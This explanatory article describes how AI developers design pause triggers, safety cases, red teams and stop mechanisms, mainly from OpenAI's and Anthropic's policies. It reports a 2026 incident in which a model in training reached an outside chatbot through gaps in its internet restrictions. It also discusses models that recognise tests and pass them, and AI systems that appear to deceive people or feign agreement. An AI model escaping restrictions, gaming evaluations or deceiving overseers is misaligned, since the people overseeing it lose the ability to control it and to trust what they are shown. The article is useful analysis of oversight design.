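# Built-in dissent and advance commitments to pause at AI developers

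## What are pause triggers and built-in dissent, and why would a company adopt them?

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, one of its unreleased models, had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the company's responses, which included pausing all internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, while allowing those that did to continue.

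According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's own policy required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Such a rule contains a *pause trigger*, a condition stated in advance that should stop a named activity if it is met. The activity might be training a model, using it inside the company or releasing it. Pause triggers are a form of *advance commitment*, a promise a company makes before it has the evidence, in order to limit its later decisions. Developers usually put pause triggers in a *frontier safety policy*, a published document that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and decisions. OpenAI's policy is the Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023.

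Built-in or *institutionalised dissent* is a standing role, team or procedure whose job is to look for reasons why a safety claim is wrong. One example is a red team, which attacks a model's safeguards to test whether they hold. Even a good objection from an engineer in a meeting doesn't count as built-in dissent if nobody assigned that engineer to object.

A *capability threshold* is a described level of model ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards or a stop. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment gives the example of a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Since nobody can run that experiment, developers rely on easier substitutes, such as questions about biology and chemistry, and can act when a model does well on those. The *safety margin* is the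 gap between the test result that triggers action and the level of ability thought to be dangerous.

The *burden of proof* determines whether a developer facing unclear evidence proceeds unless someone shows danger or stops unless someone shows safety. OpenAI's words "cannot rule out" put the burden on showing safety. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the August assessment was preliminary and that the company had not classified Astra as Critical, yet the restrictions already applied. OpenAI did classify Astra as Critical on 1 September. A developer that has to show safety can use a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A *resumption condition* is what the developer must show before restarting a paused activity. *Marginal risk* is the risk one developer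 adds to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. A company that considers marginal risk may conclude that pausing achieves little when a rival already sells an equally capable model.

### Where a stop can fall

A frontier model, one near the limit of what current systems can do, takes months to make. The developer first trains it on a vast quantity of text and other data. Further training follows, much of it *RL training* (reinforcement learning), in which the developer rewards the model for the results of its actions, such as writing a program that runs correctly. Staff test the model along the way. *Internal deployment* begins during or after the later training. The developer's own staff or systems use the model, often to write code and run experiments, before any public release, if there is one. The developer may first release the model to a few selected customers. A company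 can therefore decline to start a larger training run, halt RL training, restrict internal use, hold back a release, or withdraw a model already on sale.

The early stops matter because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company can use it. Thieves can steal its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, and a model with access to tools can act on outside systems while it is still being trained or tested. The evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that a developer unable to stop its model from helping with bioweapons would have to refrain from deploying it, "including internally". A developer unable to protect the weights would have to secure them as far as possible and build no more models with such capabilities until its security improved. Karnofsky goes further in his primer, writing that a developer without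 adequate safeguards should not even store a model that has crossed the capability threshold.

By 2026 this had become a practical matter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on safeguards at every stage of training. The company had already set automated monitors to read Astra's written reasoning during training and evaluation and to alert security staff to risky actions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also ties the Critical level to stronger safeguards both during development and before release.

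### Why not simply decide when the time comes?

The people who assess a model's safety mostly work for the company that wants to sell it, and their pay, shares and standing with colleagues may all improve if the launch goes ahead. This is a problem if the company has no pause triggers or built-in dissent and simply judges each model on its merits as launch approaches. The incentives can affect even honest assessors, because test results leave room for interpretation. As Karnofsky's primer notes, a model that seems to lack a dangerous ability may show it under different prompts, after further training or with more tools. A model that seems to have the ability may only be repeating memorised answers to similar tasks. A careful person could read a given result either way, and someone who hopes to launch has a reason to prefer the reassuring interpretation.

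Money and effort already spent add to the pressure to continue. Psychologists call the tendency to persist with a failing course of action *escalation of commitment*. In the classic experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played a company's financial officer. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million, while others were told that a different officer had made that choice. All of them then saw how the chosen division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. Students gave the most money to the original division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

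Later work supports only part of that finding. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 400 people recruited online. Out of $20 million, participants gave these average amounts to the division chosen first:

| | Participant made the first choice | Someone else made it |
|---|---|---|
| The choice had gone well | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
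| The choice had gone badly | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

Personal responsibility raised commitment by about four-tenths of a standard deviation. Bad results lowered it, the reverse of what Staw had found, and there was no sign that responsibility and failure had an extra effect in combination. An earlier attempt, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021), found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects.

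The evidence that managers commit further to a project *because* it is going badly is therefore weak. There is better evidence that people favour a course they chose themselves, whether the news is good or bad. That is still a reason to have someone who did not approve the project decide whether to launch. Kenneth Dunegan tested this remedy in a working organisation instead of a classroom and found conditional support for it. However, results from experiments with imaginary money may not apply to a very expensive training run.

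Persisting can also be rational for the company. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, pointed out that spending more can often recover an earlier loss. Once a developer has trained a model, the training money is spent whether or not it launches, and the remaining cost of a launch may be small compared with the expected income. Even a manager without psychological bias would find stopping less attractive at that point than at the outset.

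The third difficulty is *time inconsistency*, in which a plan that looks best when someone makes it no longer looks best to the same person when the time comes to carry it out. Suppose managers give future costs half the weight of immediate ones, and a delay would cost 10 and prevent harm that would cost 15. In January, when both costs are in the future, they weigh 5 against 7.5 and promise to delay. In August, the cost of delay is immediate but the harm is still in the future, so they weigh 10 against 7.5 and launch, even though they have learned nothing new.

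The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people deal with this in themselves. In *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980), he asked why it is so hard to do what one has already decided to do. *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* describes everyday remedies, such as putting the alarm clock across the room or giving a trustworthy friend authority to police one's cigarettes. A New Year's resolution is a weaker device. As *A Nobel Winner Can Help You Keep Your Resolutions* explains, it works by making a lapse more damaging, since the person who breaks it loses confidence as well as the thing resolved upon, but plenty of people break theirs anyway.

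A company can abandon a voluntary safety policy, although doing so in public damages its reputation. A commitment would be harder to escape if an outside body had the power to block a release, because the decision would no longer be the company's alone.

The best argument for leaving managers some freedom is that companies learn things after they commit to a rule. They may find that a safeguard works better than they expected, or that they drew a threshold in the wrong place. A rule strict enough to keep managers from giving in to temptation will also keep them from acting on what they learn. For this reason METR asked developers not to change their policies in a rushed or opaque way, rather than never to change them. An amendment procedure can be used to relax a rule for good reasons or bad ones, so it matters a great deal who operates it.

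### Why each device needs the other

A developer could have a clear threshold for pausing but nobody whose job is to question how it is applied. The staff who run the tests would then decide how hard to try to draw out the model's dangerous ability, which results count, and whether an alarming score is a fluke. If they don't try hard, the score stays low. The company can then release a model that is past the threshold without technically breaking its promise, because nobody judged that the threshold had been crossed.

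If a company has sceptics but no trigger, its managers can ignore what the sceptics find. For example, a red team might report that it broke the safeguards in an afternoon. The managers could record the finding and still launch on schedule, because no rule requires them to act on it.

The remedy is to make the critics' result part of the condition. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in its first policy. It committed not to deploy models of a certain level if world-class red-teamers could show any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, and its announcement distinguished this from a commitment merely to carry out red-teaming. Karnofsky's primer describes the same arrangement, in which a dedicated team, perhaps from outside the company, certifies the safeguards only if it has tried and failed to defeat them. Even then, the company keeps considerable influence over the result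 if it chooses the team and decides how long the team gets and what it may see.

### Origins

The idea took its present form in September 2023, when METR proposed that developers specify what level of capability they could handle safely with their current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. METR said a good "responsible scaling policy" would cover limits (which observations would show that continuing was unsafe), protections, evaluation, response (which had to include readiness to pause) and accountability. For the most extreme capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, METR thought a policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely.

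Part of METR's case for adoption was that people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought the worries premature could both sign a promise that would take effect only if dangerous capabilities appeared. A company could also use the promise to decide which protections to build first, and everyone would get practice for later regulation. These attractions are in some tension with the problem of time inconsistency, because sceptics who sign expecting never to have to act on the promise will be tested only when they have to. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and the following month it edited its post after readers worried that it was presenting such policies as a good substitute for regulation. It also doubted whether tests could catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

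Anthropic published its policy that month and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* says it was the first such policy from any company. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, and required stricter demonstrations of safety at each higher level. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of stronger models if their abilities got ahead of the company's safety measures. Anthropic also gave commercial reasons for the policy. It compared the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a sale, assured customers that current products would not change, and hoped for a "race to the top" in which developers would have to solve safety problems to keep scaling.

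Governments then took up the idea. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. In the strongest clause, the companies commit "in the extreme" "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below the thresholds (AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The companies were to set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments and other trusted parties "as appropriate", and could change their approach if they published their reasons. The commitments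 were voluntary, and the text contains no penalty for breaking them.

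## How is a pause trigger designed?

The Seoul commitments left each company to design its own thresholds. A common starting point is what Karnofsky, in his Carnegie Endowment primer, calls an *if-then commitment*: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or further development until it does. If the model could advise a would-be weapon-maker, for example, the safeguards require the developer to reliably prevent even a determined customer from getting such advice out of the model, and to store the weights where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them.

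An if-then commitment can be stated in one sentence, such as "if X happens, we will pause," but that sentence isn't enough to carry it out. The developer also has to decide what evidence would reveal X, how close to X is too close, how often to check, which activities stop and who orders the stop, what would allow them to restart, and who may change the rule.

### What sets a trigger off

The *signal* is whatever the developer watches for evidence of the dangerous ability. Karnofsky describes several possible tests for weapons advice, and the most informative are the most expensive. Untrained volunteers could attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless substitute for the dangerous pathogen, some with the model's help and some without. In another study, a human expert would take the model's place and advise novices over chat, and researchers could then turn the transcripts into questions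 for an automated test. The cheapest option is a quiz on biology and chemistry. It is much easier than the real task, so a low score is good evidence that the model could not replace an expert, but a high score reveals very little. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers some way behind the leaders, starts with cheap preliminary tests and sets separate thresholds for models approaching a hazard and models that have reached it.

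A pause trigger that depends only on test scores can miss failures that the tests' designers did not anticipate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The company paused access after staff saw the model fail in new ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured.

A later proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, would rely much more on a single number. They want the industry to agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Before a model passed each limit, its developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the limits would be based on *perplexity*, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well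 a model predicts the continuation of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published values for its own models, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

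A capability threshold described in words raises different problems, because assessors have to interpret it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one for systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. This identifies the user and the harm, which an exam score would not, but leaves "significantly" to the judgement of whoever applies it. If a model halved the time a student needs for each step but left the student just as likely to fail at the end, two careful assessors could disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

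Anthropic set a safety margin of 6× in its first policy. Developers can express such a margin in *effective compute*, which multiplies the computing power used in training by the efficiency of the algorithms. A developer that doubles both has four times as much effective compute.

The size of the margin limits how much a developer can scale up a model between tests. Suppose the margin is sixfold and the developer tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model that only just passes one test can grow fourfold before the next and still be short of the danger level by a factor of 1.5. If the developer tested only after every eightfold increase, the model could cross the danger level between tests without anyone noticing.

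The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes OpenAI's original promise to evaluate its frontier models at every doubling of effective compute during training. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after every fourfold increase (two doublings), or after six months of accumulated improvements to a finished model. The six-month limit matters because a developer can make a model more capable through further training or better tools without another large training run.

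### What stops, and on whose order

A trigger has to specify which activity stops. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the "High" level stops only release, until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, while the "Critical" level also affects development. Other policies allow alternatives to a pause. Under the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's framework, as Karnofsky quotes it, if a model reaches a warning level before the safeguards are ready, the company will put further deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests. That wording could allow a developer to test more closely while continuing to develop or deploy the model.

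Even a strict stop rarely covers everything. In August 2026, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead to test the model's behavior and the safeguards. When the company began moving paused work into more secure computing environments, it started with safety and alignment research. Such exceptions make sense because a stop that froze safety research would delay the evidence needed to end the stop. But a company could also use them to continue a good deal of ordinary development by labeling it safety research.

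Someone must also have the authority to order the stop. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about safeguards and release, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. That procedure is too slow when a model is already attacking an outside system during a training run.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that if its monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system will issue a top-priority alert and page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives the same deadline and says the pause is to be immediate. For all models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol, the monitoring requirement covers RL training and evaluations that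 involve tools. It also covers any use of Astra with tools.

The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If the teams spend half an hour arguing about what an alert means, that is a reason to pause. But the rule is slower than it first appears, because OpenAI also aims to issue each alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting the activity. A dangerous run could therefore continue for an hour without anyone missing a deadline.

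Staff can also miss the deadline. In September 2026 a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but staff did not shut the run down by hand until about two and a half hours later. The August rule was supposed to settle whether such a run should stop, but OpenAI said that this one had not stopped automatically as expected, which led to confusion over whether it should have stopped at all.

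In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* presented a better stopping mechanism, a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), a researcher's job first registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case and gives it an identification number. The software that runs the model then checks with Control Room before producing output for that job. Once a person or a monitoring system marks the job as stopped, the software refuses its requests, so the stop does not depend on the researcher's own code carrying out an instruction. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly to handle heavy traffic.

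If Control Room breaks down or comes under attack, it blocks all requests until it is working again. In *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, The Insider reported that this protection already applied to research on frontier models and that OpenAI would extend it to other work within days. The 35 seconds begin only when a person or system has decided to intervene, so Control Room would have shortened the September delay only if the reviewer had known that the run should stop.

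### What ends a stop, and who may rewrite the rule

OpenAI's resumption conditions have been less exact than its alert rule. After the long-running model's failures in July, the company used them to build new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring and gave users more control before restoring limited access. In August it said it wanted more evidence of alignment before starting its largest RL run, but it didn't say how much would be enough, which left the decision to its own judgment. After the September incident it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider dates the restart to 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet. The internet cut-off is the easiest of these conditions to check, because an engineer can test whether a connection exists.

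A resumption condition can also be unrelated to safety. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay ends when Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or when it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. A rival's progress could therefore end the pause even if the model were as dangerous as before, which is one reason some people want developers to pause together.

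Anyone who can amend the rule can remove the trigger. At Anthropic, changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic briefs on its risk assessments. The company must publish each new version, with a record of what changed, on or before the day it takes effect, but it need not give outsiders advance notice. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

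Anthropic never claimed that its policy was permanent. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, says Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

### The burden of proof in numbers

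An invented example shows how much the burden of proof matters. Suppose that 5% of new models at some level of ability are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 40 of them and misses 10. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless models and clears 855.

| Test result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
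|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 40 ÷ 135, about 30% |
| Clean | 10 | 855 | 10 ÷ 865, about 1.2% |

A flagged model is six times as likely to be dangerous as it seemed before the flag, but it is still probably harmless because harmless models are much more common. A company that stops only if danger is more likely than not would let the flagged model proceed, while one that stops unless the chance of danger is below 1% would halt even the model that passed.

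The two companies agree about the evidence but disagree about how harmful each kind of error would be. Let H be the harm from allowing a dangerous model to proceed, C the harm from stopping a harmless one, and p the chance that the model is dangerous. The expected loss is pH from proceeding and (1 − p)C from stopping, so stopping is better whenever p is greater than C ÷ (C + H). This threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally harmful, and 1% if allowing a dangerous model to proceed is 99 times as harmful as a needless stop. A company that describes the risk as catastrophic would find it hard to defend a rule that treats the two errors as equal.

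The starting estimate also matters. Someone who believed that 20% of such models were dangerous would put the chance at 67% after a flag and about 5% after a clean result. The flagged model would then fail under either rule. A probability threshold is therefore incomplete unless the developer also says whose starting estimate counts. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" wording in August didn't even specify how small the chance had to be for something to be ruled out.

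The company with the 1% rule could test the model again. Of the 10 dangerous models that passed the first test, an independent second test would miss 2. It would clear about 770 of the 855 harmless models that passed. A model that passed both tests would have a 2 in about 772 chance of being dangerous, or roughly 0.3%, so the company could proceed.

This calculation works only if the second test is as likely to catch a dangerous model that passed the first test as it is to catch any other dangerous model. That is doubtful if some models recognise tests, because a model that behaves well for that reason will probably do so again. Suppose that 5 of the 10 missed models recognised the first test and would pass any similar one. The second test catches 4of the other 5, which leaves 6 dangerous models among about 776 with two clean results. The chance of danger is then about 0.8%, and further tests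 of the same kind hardly reduce it. If all 10 had recognised the test, the second clean result would provide no reassurance.

Two tests can share a weakness even when the model isn't deliberately underperforming. If one team writes both tests and uses the same prompting methods, both may miss the same ability. Having a different team write one of the tests with different methods would help, although it might not help with a model that recognises tests in general.

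Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty in its policy. It declines to guarantee that it will keep meeting its recommended standard on sabotage, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers track whether models recognise when they are being tested and set specific blocking thresholds, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Such a threshold would tie a pause to the quality of the evidence. A developer could have to stop because it could no longer trust a reassuring score, even if no test had shown the model to be dangerous.

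### Why Anthropic's thresholds kept moving

Anthropic's changelog shows how hard it is to turn these principles into lasting rules. In October 2024 the company dropped the 6× margin, along with a rule about using 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities. It said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set the size of the margin with confidence. It instead required testers to match the effort expected of real adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. The explanation is honest, but uncertainty about the right margin is also an argument for a larger one. Removing the number made it harder for outsiders to tell whether any margin remained.

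The same revision extended the maximum time between comprehensive assessments from three months to six. Anthropic had found that the shorter interval led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and over developing better methods. A hurried test may miss what a slower one would find, but the longer interval also lets a model improve for twice as long before another comprehensive assessment is due.

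In May 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, making it easier to reach in one respect and harder in another. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help an expert-backed team make weapons that might do far more damage than COVID-19. The new wording lowers the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19. But helping a team that already has experts is no longer enough, because the model must now be able to replace a type of specialist so rare that there are perhaps a few hundred in the world.

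The threshold for automated research was the hardest to define. Anthropic worries that AI systems might speed up AI research so much that other dangers arrive before anyone has prepared for them. It would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The threshold would also be crossed if AI progress accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably involved automated research, but it was difficult to specify how much acceleration counts as dramatic.

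Anthropic's threshold is double the rate of progress, meaning as much progress in one year as one would expect in two. In its example, developers use 3 times as much computing power in a year and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a ninefold increase in effective compute. Two such years would produce an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress means achieving that increase in one year. An 18-fold increase would fall well short. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough either, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its output.

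Whether a rate is double depends on what it is compared with, and Anthropic changed the comparison. It reworded the test in April and again in July. It described the April revision as mostly a clarification, although the revision made some substantive changes.

| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress must be double | the rate expected without significant AI contributions to research | that rate, and also the fastest rate seen over at least three model generations without such contributions |
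| If the trend continues | it could lead to even greater acceleration | it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration |

The difference matters if progress from other sources is slowing down. Suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year and would now grow only threefold without AI's help, but AI research keeps it growing ninefold. Two years of threefold growth make a ninefold increase, so AI has doubled the rate from what it would otherwise be. That satisfies the comparison in the April version but not the one in the July version, because ninefold growth is no faster than the earlier record.

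Anthropic intended this result. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and overall progress may well stay steady if AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown elsewhere. But under the July wording, AI could be responsible for most of the progress in the field without crossing this part of the threshold. A stricter definition also postpones two consequences of crossing it. Once a model crosses the threshold, it counts as "highly capable", which activates Anthropic's conditional promise to delay when it has a clear lead, and the company must get an outside review if its public risk report on the model leaves out important information.

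Some revisions expanded the policy. The October 2024 version added the first threshold for AI research, and the March 2025 version split it into one for automating entry-level research and another for dramatic acceleration. But Anthropic also loosened or removed several of the most specific rules, and wrote in July that the automated-research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Fixed numbers or safety cases?

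In October 2024, Anthropic also moved from numerical tripwires towards argument-based triggers. It stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the dangerous capabilities. Under a *numerical tripwire*, work continues by default until a measurement passes a fixed value, whereas under an *argument-based trigger*, work is stopped by default until the developer has accepted a safety case.

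When a pause trigger is a number, people can see when they have passed it. A company can plan its safeguards around that number, and a manager who wants to launch has less room to explain away a bad result. A numerical trigger can also work quickly, because nobody has to write or judge a long argument first.

A numerical trigger may measure the wrong thing. Anthropic gave this as a reason for its change, saying that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or stop models that were well short of dangerous. Thezvi saw a related danger in OpenAI's first framework, which was that a company treating safety requirements as boxes to tick could satisfy them all while defeating their purpose. He worried more that a model might suddenly improve in a way no one had anticipated when writing the tests.

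A safety case can include any kind of evidence, even strange behaviour that no test was designed to find. OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it is released to outside customers. The Insider reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case.

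But a safety case is of little use if the standard it has to meet is weak. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in September 2026 and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Anthropic recognises in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. A team that has spent a year building a model can usually construct some argument for releasing it, so the value of a safety case depends heavily on who reviews it and whether that person ever rejects one.

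Anthropic's current policy also shows that a developer can adopt the arguments without the trigger. The company recommends that every frontier developer make a strong case for safety at each threshold, but it does not promise to follow the recommendations on its own. Its main risk reports appear every three to six months and cover models already in use, though it also promises to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers judge the reports valuable for transparency but largely reliant on self-reporting. GovAI still thinks it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's candour, but publishing an argument does not commit the company to stopping a model.

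A developer deciding whether to begin a large training run has time to write a safety case and let others attack it. Staff who receive an alert at three in the morning don't have that time, so a deadline and a default are more useful to them. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case before a research job starts, and has a fast rule that can stop the job afterwards. The September incident suggests that the fast rule needs to be simple enough for a tired reviewer to apply without asking what it means.

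### The thresholds people would have set in 2020

Some critics think that developers should have paused already. They suggest that a sensible person writing if-then commitments in 2020 would have included a pause if AI systems appeared to deceive people or to feign agreement with their developers' goals. AI systems have since done such things, or come close. The critics therefore propose *retroactive if-then commitments*, under which companies would act as though they had made those promises in 2020. This would mean pausing at least until safety researchers had agreed on the necessary safeguards and the companies had put them in place.

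This complaint draws on the problem of time inconsistency. People get used to each new ability, so a result that would have alarmed them a few years earlier comes to seem normal. The critics also think a developer should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting until it is definitely dangerous, so they reject the defense that the models only nearly reached the old thresholds. Their standard is close to the 1% rule in the example above.

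The usual reply is that early thresholds predicted harm poorly. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company reduced this to a checkpoint, which would prompt further tests and faster preparation but would not automatically raise the required level of protection. It said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed the abilities it had first described called for the stronger safeguards. If the company was right, a developer that kept to the original rule would have spent time and money on unnecessary protections.

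The reply is somewhat persuasive, because people writing in 2020 had never seen a system like today's and had to guess which abilities would matter. A deceptive answer in a laboratory test may also pose little danger if the model cannot do much with the deception. The critics' condition for resuming development is also a problem, since safety researchers may never agree and the pause might therefore never end.

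But a company can claim that any threshold was badly chosen, and it has the most reason to do so when it is about to cross one. The claim is more convincing if the company made it before its own model came close to the threshold, and if it can point to evidence about harm that was not available when it wrote the rule. In its note on self-copying, Anthropic reports a change of belief but does not give the evidence for it.

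## What have AI developers promised, and who can override it?

A threshold restrains a company only if the people who want to launch cannot override it. By 2025, twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published a frontier safety policy. The policies differ in what the company promises to stop, who gives the order and who can reverse it.

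Some companies promised to stop development, while others promised only to hold back a release. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe if the company could not reduce the risk. If a model made a catastrophe significantly easier without fully enabling it, Meta would not release the model but could keep working on it. In its framework of the same month, Microsoft promised to pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Amazon promised only that it would not deploy a model past its thresholds without suitable safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework barred the general release of a model past a critical capability level until an internal governance body accepted the safety case.

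In August 2025 xAI made it a condition of release that the model answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of forbidden requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. Anyone with the test set can check that, but the standard is weaker than it sounds. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰).

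Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed decision procedures. In 2026, OpenAI added a second policy that explains how it meets new laws.

| Policy | Evidence that triggers action | What must stop | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who can change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic's judgement that a model has crossed a described capability threshold | Nothing automatically; development and deployment in two situations that depend on competitors | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval is necessary if marginal risk plays a major role | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves after consulting the Trust |
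| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Test results and wider judgement that a model is High or Critical | High: release. Critical: further development as well | Chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Board | Chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Remaining risk above the acceptable level | Release | As in the Preparedness Framework | As in the Preparedness Framework; an Irish subsidiary's board has oversight for the EU | Legal department runs the process; board committee and Irish board see material changes |

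If OpenAI finds that a model is dangerous enough, it is supposed to stop until safeguards are ready. When Anthropic makes the same finding, two executives judge an argument about whether the benefits justify the risk.

### What Anthropic promises to do on its own

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two standards for each capability threshold, one for Anthropic and a more ambitious one for the whole industry. For models that could help someone with a basic scientific education make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises that it "will maintain or improve" its existing protections. These include automated filters that block dangerous conversations, controls on trusted users whom the company exempts from the filters, and payments to outsiders who find ways around them.

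Under the industry standard, a developer should make a strong argument that individual users and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but declines to guarantee that it will, because attackers adapt. Anthropic would plainly break a promise by switching off its filters. But if attackers learned to defeat the filters while they were running, the danger could be just as great, and Anthropic could still argue that it had kept its promise.

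At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic promises to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also promises to improve its red team until it is better at finding ways past the safeguards than all the participants in its public bounty programmes combined. But Anthropic "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced", so it could keep every promise and still have a model it considered dangerous.

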